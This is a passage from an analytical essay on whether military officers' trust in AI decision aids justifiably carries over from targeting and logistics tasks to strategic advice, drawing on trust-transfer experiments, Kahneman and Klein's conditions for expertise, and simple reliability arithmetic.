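Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, imagine an AI adviser with a virtual seat on the US National Security Council. They argue that it would affect the speed of decisions, leaders' perceptions and groupthink, in which members of a group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. In the War College exercise, an officer cited the machine's approval after the team had found its mistake, and in the British exercise the technical experts dominated the discussion. A survey that questions people one at a time would miss both, which is some reason to study groups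 as well as individuals.

Many scholars expect AI to make crises escalate faster, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that leaders will be more cautious because they recognise AI's risks. The experts Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg surveyed responded in a somewhat similar way when AI analysed their intelligence. However, a survey scenario puts no pressure on respondents, and the article describes the evidence on AI and nuclear stability as "nascent" at best.

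### Where the factors match

The table compares these findings with those from tactical tasks. As before, the tactical column includes Lushenko's nine-feature survey.

| Factor | Tactical tasks | Campaign staffs | Strategic advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability or testing | Raised senior officers' trust and cadets' reliance | A condition for many Finnish officers | British officials wanted more assurance than for other intelligence |
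| Human control | Senior officers preferred shared control | Finnish officers wanted people to decide on lethal force | Nearly all American practitioners wanted people to decide on nuclear use |
| Regulation | Raised senior officers' trust | Finnish officers had to assume that AI's use was legal | Two thirds of American practitioners worried about the lack of international norms |
| Understandable logic | Not tested | A condition for many Finnish officers | British officials were uneasy about models nobody could interpret |
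| Human or AI adviser | Made almost no difference to cadets | Not tested | American experts were less willing to act on AI analysis |
| Independent confirmation | Not tested | Not tested | Made British officials readier to trust AI-enriched intelligence |

Reliability and human control are the strongest candidates for common factors because people raise them at every level. The table can't show that they matter equally, since it combines measured effects with conditions that officers wrote down and requests that officials made in an exercise. For example, an officer's statement that testing is essential doesn't show how much another year of testing would increase their trust in a tool.

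Some factors may seem specific to the strategic level only because nobody asked about them at lower levels. For example, a targeting officer who checks a tool's marks against other intelligence is also looking for independent confirmation, and can also be fooled by a faked image. Political accountability is more plausibly specific to the strategic level. A captain may have to justify a strike to a commander or a court, but a minister who goes to war on an AI's advice may have to justify that decision to parliament, voters and allies.

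Civilian deaths had the largest effect in Lushenko's survey, but the Finnish survey, the War College games and the British exercise did not vary them. Nor did they test whether people would lose trust in a tool that often recommended escalation. Their results therefore don't show that campaign staffs and strategic advisers are indifferent to either.

The evidence is thinnest for the people who make the decisions. The 16 British officials were senior, but they faced one fictional problem about an election rather than a choice about war. The American survey included former under secretaries and retired generals, but its results combine their answers with those of academics and technologists. None of these studies reports separate results for ministers, heads of government or serving theatre commanders.

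Serving campaign staff and strategic advisers are unlikely to have time for a long experiment, so recently retired ones may be the most practical substitutes. Researchers could give them all the same crisis briefings, attribute each briefing at random to a human analyst or an AI system, and vary the source's past accuracy and whether independent intelligence agrees. Fifty participants could be enough to detect a large effect if each judged several briefings.

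## Whether experience at one level justifies trust at another

The studies so far compare different people using different tools. None follows an officer from a targeting cell to a strategic staff, so they can't show whether the officer's trust in one tool carries over to the next. Whether it does is a question of psychology, separate from whether it should. The danger is that trust carries over when it shouldn't. Brenner, in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, warns that AI's power to improve military tactics could create a "seductive belief" that it can also beat human judgement in strategic decisions.

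### How trust spreads between tasks

The most direct experiment on this question used robots. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people a robot that picked up objects or moved around a mock apartment. In a virtual-reality version, a self-driving car parked or dealt with junctions. Participants sorted the tasks by type and difficulty and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the machine to be able to do three of them. They then watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and rated the same three again.

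Trust spread mainly between tasks of the same type. In the apartment, people's trust in the task they had watched differed from their trust in a similar task by only 0.28 points, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. Trust in tasks of the other type also changed after the demonstrations, but by less.

Task difficulty also affected how far trust carried over. Among people who saw the car succeed, trust in an easier task differed by 1.25 points from trust in the task they had watched, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. If officers think predicting a government's reaction is harder than spotting a launcher, they may carry little trust from the targeting cell up to the strategic level. They may carry more trust down, assuming that a tool that predicted a crisis correctly can also count tanks.

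The participants were mostly young people recruited around a university, who each saw two demonstrations and had nothing at stake. An officer with two years of experience might generalise more boldly than they did, or might have learned to be more cautious.

Soh and colleagues also built a mathematical model of trust transfer. In the model, a user has an estimate of how well the machine will do each task, and the estimates for similar tasks are linked. When the machine does better than expected at one task, the user's estimate for another task rises too. In a simplified version:

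$$\text{rise in the other estimate} = \frac{k}{1+\sigma^2} \times \text{surprise}$$

Here $k$ is the similarity between the two tasks, from 0 to 1, and the surprise is how far the performance exceeded the user's expectation. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ represents how much luck affects a single performance, and the 1 is the user's initial uncertainty about each task. (The full model uses successes and failures instead of a continuous score, and converts the estimates into trust between 0 and 1.)

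Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 and a targeting tool does one unit better than an officer expected. The estimate then rises by $0.8/1.25 = 0.64$ for a task with a similarity of 0.8, such as finding vehicles in a different region, and by $0.2/1.25 = 0.16$ for a task with a similarity of 0.2, such as forecasting an enemy government's response.

A longer record helps only up to a point. If the tool keeps performing one unit better than the officer first expected, luck averages out and the rises in the two estimates approach limits of 0.8 and 0.2. In this model, however many targets the tool gets right, the officer's uncertainty about the forecasting task, measured as a variance, never falls below 96 per cent of its starting value ($1 - 0.2^2$).

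In the model, people combine evidence rationally, so an officer who followed it would be right to carry some trust over if $k$ was accurate. But $k$ is *perceived* similarity, which Soh and colleagues estimated partly from the wording of the task descriptions, and wording can mislead. "Find the enemy's most vulnerable targets" could describe a search for launchers in a satellite image or a judgement about which oil ports an enemy can't do without. The same screen layout and company logo could also make the two jobs seem more alike than they are.

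### One assistant with several jobs

Modern software makes this problem more common, because one system can do many unrelated jobs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel plans and 90 per cent on questions about images. Participants did ten rounds of each task, learned the right answer after every round and repeatedly estimated the assistant's accuracy.

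People carried some of their belief about the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. If one participant finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another's, their first estimate for the next task was typically 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, an officer who leaves a targeting cell believing that a tool is right 95 per cent of the time would start about 10 points higher on a new task than one who left believing it was right 65 per cent of the time. People who thought the assistant more accurate also handed it more of the work.

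Biswas and colleagues consider it rational to reset trust completely with each new assistant. That seems too strict, because a company that builds one good tool is more likely to build another. In their experiment, though, carrying trust over misled people, because those who came from the image questions always got a less accurate assistant next, and those who came from grammar always got a more accurate one.

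Participants also revised their estimates only about half as fast as the evidence warranted. A mistaken first impression would still wear off in a targeting cell, where results arrive every day, but on a strategic staff it might last for an officer's whole posting.

However, people don't generalise from everything. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 judgements about whether a model's answer to one question changed people's expectations for another. For most randomly chosen pairs, the first answer didn't change expectations for the second. A single answer is much weaker evidence than ten rounds with the same assistant, which may explain why Biswas and colleagues found more carry-over.

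When people did generalise, they could make serious misjudgements. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees it succeed at the first two will reasonably but wrongly expect it to do basic calculus. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models of the time could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people became overconfident after a few good answers. Today's models are far more capable, but an officer can still misjudge their limits.

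### When one component fails

Distrust can spread too. If a car's automatic cruise control fails, a driver with *component-specific* trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while one with *system-wide* trust also starts to doubt the lane-keeping and the parking assistant.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice studied 36 people on a simulated drone flight. Participants tracked a moving target while watching two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants tended not to judge them separately. Their journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), reports the same tendency even when one aid never made a mistake. The participants were busy, and judging each aid separately takes effort. A tired staff officer with a dozen applications on one screen might do the same.

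It is less clear how far this applies to everyday systems or trained soldiers. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, still called it unresolved whether people who use several automated subsystems tell them apart. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, describes research by the US Air Force and two contractors into how pilots' trust in one component affects their trust in the whole system. Because that research concerns pilots and drones, it can't show whether a failure in a targeting tool would reduce trust in a strategic AI adviser.

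If officers do form system-wide trust, errors at one level of war could reduce their trust in a shared platform at every level. A few widely reported targeting errors might make generals ignore the platform's fuel forecasts, even if those forecasts are excellent.

### What experience can teach

Whether an officer's experience is a good guide depends on what the job allowed them to learn. The standard source is Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career studying the flaws of expert judgement and Klein its successes, but they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition requires an environment with regular patterns, and enough practice with rapid and clear feedback to learn them. Confidence does not show that an intuition is sound, because people feel confident in their bad intuitions too.

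Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuitions such as a firefighter's sense that a building will collapse. An officer's sense of when to believe a tool is also an intuition, so the same conditions should apply. An analyst who checks hundreds of marked vehicles against drone footage may notice that the software struggles with long shadows. An adviser who receives one forecast a year about a foreign government has little chance of noticing a similar weakness.

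Kahneman and Klein cite a review that sorted professions by whether their experienced members performed well. It found that experienced photo interpreters did and experienced intelligence analysts did not. Many professionals have what Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise", which means they are skilled at some of their tasks but not at others. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An officer could be an excellent judge of a platform's vehicle detection and a poor judge of its political forecasts, without being able to sense that the second judgment is less reliable.

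Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who thought he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid and felt their tongues to check. His predictions came true because he infected patients by not washing his hands between them. A strategic tool could appear reliable for the same reason. If a government mobilises because the tool warns that a neighbour is about to attack, and the neighbour then attacks out of fear, the warning will look correct.

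Skill can still improve some strategic judgements. Kahneman and Klein compare warfare to poker, where skill improves the odds without guaranteeing the result, but they consider long-term political forecasts close to impossible. So an adviser might learn how far to trust a tool's predictions about whether an enemy will disperse its aircraft after a raid, but not about whether the enemy's government will survive the decade.

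A strategic tool might also be better than a human adviser even if no officer could learn from experience when to trust it. Algorithms often outperform people where patterns are weak, because they apply those patterns consistently. But wars and crises are short of three things that Kahneman and Klein say such algorithms need: a body of similar cases, a clear measure of success and fairly stable conditions.

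### How many successes are enough

Some arithmetic shows how much the amount of feedback matters. Suppose a tool has been right $n$ times in a row. With 95 per cent confidence, its reliability is at least $r$, where:

$$r^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad r = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes in a row | Lowest reliability consistent with the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
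| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Showing that a tool is 95 per cent reliable takes 59 successes in a row. Five correct forecasts in five crises would earn a tool a strong reputation, but they support a reliability of only about 55 per cent. The tool may be far better than that, but a tool that is right 55 per cent of the time would also get five in a row about once in twenty attempts, so five successes are too few to rule out a reliability that low.

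An error matters much more when the record is short. If the tool is wrong in one of the five crises, the lower limit drops from 55 to 34 per cent. A targeting cell that finds one error can still reach the 95 per cent standard with 93 trials instead of 59, which might take a few more days. At one crisis every two years, a government would need 118 years to observe even 59 crises.

The formula also gives the strategic tool too much credit, because it treats the trials as independent and equally hard. Five crises with the same opponent may test the same assumption five times. A tool that assumes the opponent always backs down will have a perfect record until the opponent first stands firm.

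### Correcting the wrong mistake

Even when results arrive, people may learn the wrong lesson from them. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had people command one side in a naval battle game, dividing five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Each game lasted up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to the defence, and another recommended how many to send on the attack. Parakh and Feigh analysed 26 players, who each played six games.

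Players tended to score best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The timing of the attack mattered less. The defensive adviser recommended something else, so a player who kept losing usually needed to overrule it. But after bad games, players who kept the same defence often switched from an early attack to a late one, against the other adviser's recommendation. They did this much less often after good games.

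Players may have delayed their attacks after a defeat because delaying felt safe, but this often meant they changed the part of their plan that mattered less. After a failed campaign, a strategic staff might similarly blame the software that chose the targets when the real mistake was a forecast that the enemy would negotiate.

The study is small, and Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from players' scores rather than by proof. They also asked players how much they trusted each adviser but have not analysed the answers alongside these choices, so the result doesn't show which adviser players distrusted, only what they changed. Still, the delay was only a few minutes, and players could see a running score throughout. Learning which adviser to blame should be much harder when the result takes years and several governments have acted in the meantime.

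### Good data and clear aims

The studies of feedback concern what users can learn. A tool's own performance depends on similar conditions. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which makes two other things more valuable: good data and clear judgement. By judgement they mean deciding what matters and how much. War may supply neither. An earlier version of the argument, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks by these two conditions:

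| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines should work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

The boxes cut across the levels of war, so they do not rank strategy at the bottom. Fuel forecasts for a brigade and for a whole theatre both have clear aims and plenty of records, so experience with the first is fairly good evidence about the second. Targeting can have clear aims but poor data, for example when an army moves from desert to forest and its software has seen few images of the new terrain. An officer might therefore have better grounds for extending trust from a battalion's supply tool to a theatre's than for extending trust in targeting software from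 one battlefield to the next.

Enemies also make a tool's past performance a less useful guide. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, an adversary will change the problem. A tool that found launchers reliably last year may face decoys this year. Prediction has improved a great deal since they wrote, so some of their examples may now belong in a different category. But a better model can't determine what a government should want from a war, and it has no data on the wars that leaders avoided.

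### What can reasonably carry over

There is still a good case for some carry-over, mainly because tools at different levels share data and software. Suppose a strategic tool warns of an attack because it has counted vehicles massing near a border. The count is right 95 per cent of the time, and a correct count leads to a correct warning 60 per cent of the time. If the warning is right only when both steps are, it is right 57 per cent of the time ($0.95 \times 0.60$), and even a perfect detector would raise that only to 60 per cent. An officer who has used the same vehicle detector in a targeting cell has good evidence of how accurate the count is, but none of how often a correct count leads to a correct warning.

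Officers may have better grounds for carrying distrust from one level to another than for carrying trust, because a faulty shared part can be enough to ruin a whole tool, while a working one is not enough to make it reliable. If decoys cut the detector's accuracy to 50 per cent, the warning is right only 30 per cent of the time, however good the reasoning that follows. Keller and Rice's participants were wrong to treat a perfect aid like the faulty one beside it, because the two differed in reliability, but an officer has good reason to doubt two tools that both depend on one faulty detector.

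Common testing standards are another reason for trust to carry over between levels. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US military monograph, proposes measures of whether a system makes the battlefield easier to understand, supports sound reasoning under uncertainty and improves decisions through feedback. These measures are not specific to one level. If the same office used them to test a targeting tool and then a strategic one, an officer who had found the office honest about the first would have a reason to believe its report on the second.

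But the officer would be trusting the testers, and would still need a separate result for each task. The Finnish officers wanted thorough testing before they relied on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield. Testers can check such a picture against the actual positions of units, but they can't check a forecast about ending a war in the same way. A shared certificate could also do harm. The West Point cadets followed an adviser more often when its label said "extensive testing", although the label had nothing to do with the adviser's accuracy.

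Officers also learn how tools fail and bring that knowledge to new jobs. Someone who has seen software present a week-old image as current will ask in any job how old the information is. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that armed forces document system flaws and user mistakes, much as they already report accidents. Such records could help a strategic staff even if none of its members had worked in a targeting cell.

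This kind of experience mostly justifies better checking, which may raise or lower trust. Somewhat encouragingly, Kahneman and Klein find that people who get clear feedback and face direct consequences, such as logistics specialists, usually resist making judgements outside their competence. But experience with one system is of limited use with another, because different software fails in different ways. Anyone who looks at the image can often see an image detector's mistake. A language model, however, can write a fluent assessment of an enemy government from a false premise, and years of checking vehicle detections won't have taught an officer to notice the error.

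Exercises come closest to answering the objection, because they can supply feedback that real crises don't. Kahneman and Klein say that fire commanders learn partly from virtual experience. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) adds some evidence from search-and-rescue trials with robots. Operators came to trust the robots' autonomy over time, and did so faster when they watched the robots complete, unaided, courses like those the operators had already run themselves. One operator concluded that the robots were "more capable than I gave them credit for".

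A staff that played two short crisis games each working day would have 59 results in about six weeks. It could also replay a game with one decision changed, to see which choice had caused a defeat. This would address the mistake that Parakh and Feigh's players made. Parakh and Feigh recommend that software show how much each decision contributed to the result. The scripted enemy is still the weakness, because a tool can earn an excellent record if it and the script are wrong about the other government in the same way.

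Staffs could avoid that problem by scoring a tool's predictions against real events. Each morning they might ask it whether a particular fleet will leave port that week, or whether a foreign ministry will accept a meeting. Within a few months they would have a useful record of its performance at the strategic level, and could reasonably trust it with similar questions. The record would be weaker evidence for its view on whether the enemy would make peace after losing its oil ports, but staffs might be tempted to trust that too. Kahneman and Klein describe the same temptation among intelligence analysts, whose confidence comes largely from short-term judgements on which they get plenty of feedback, and who learn of their long-term failures late and find them hard to interpret.
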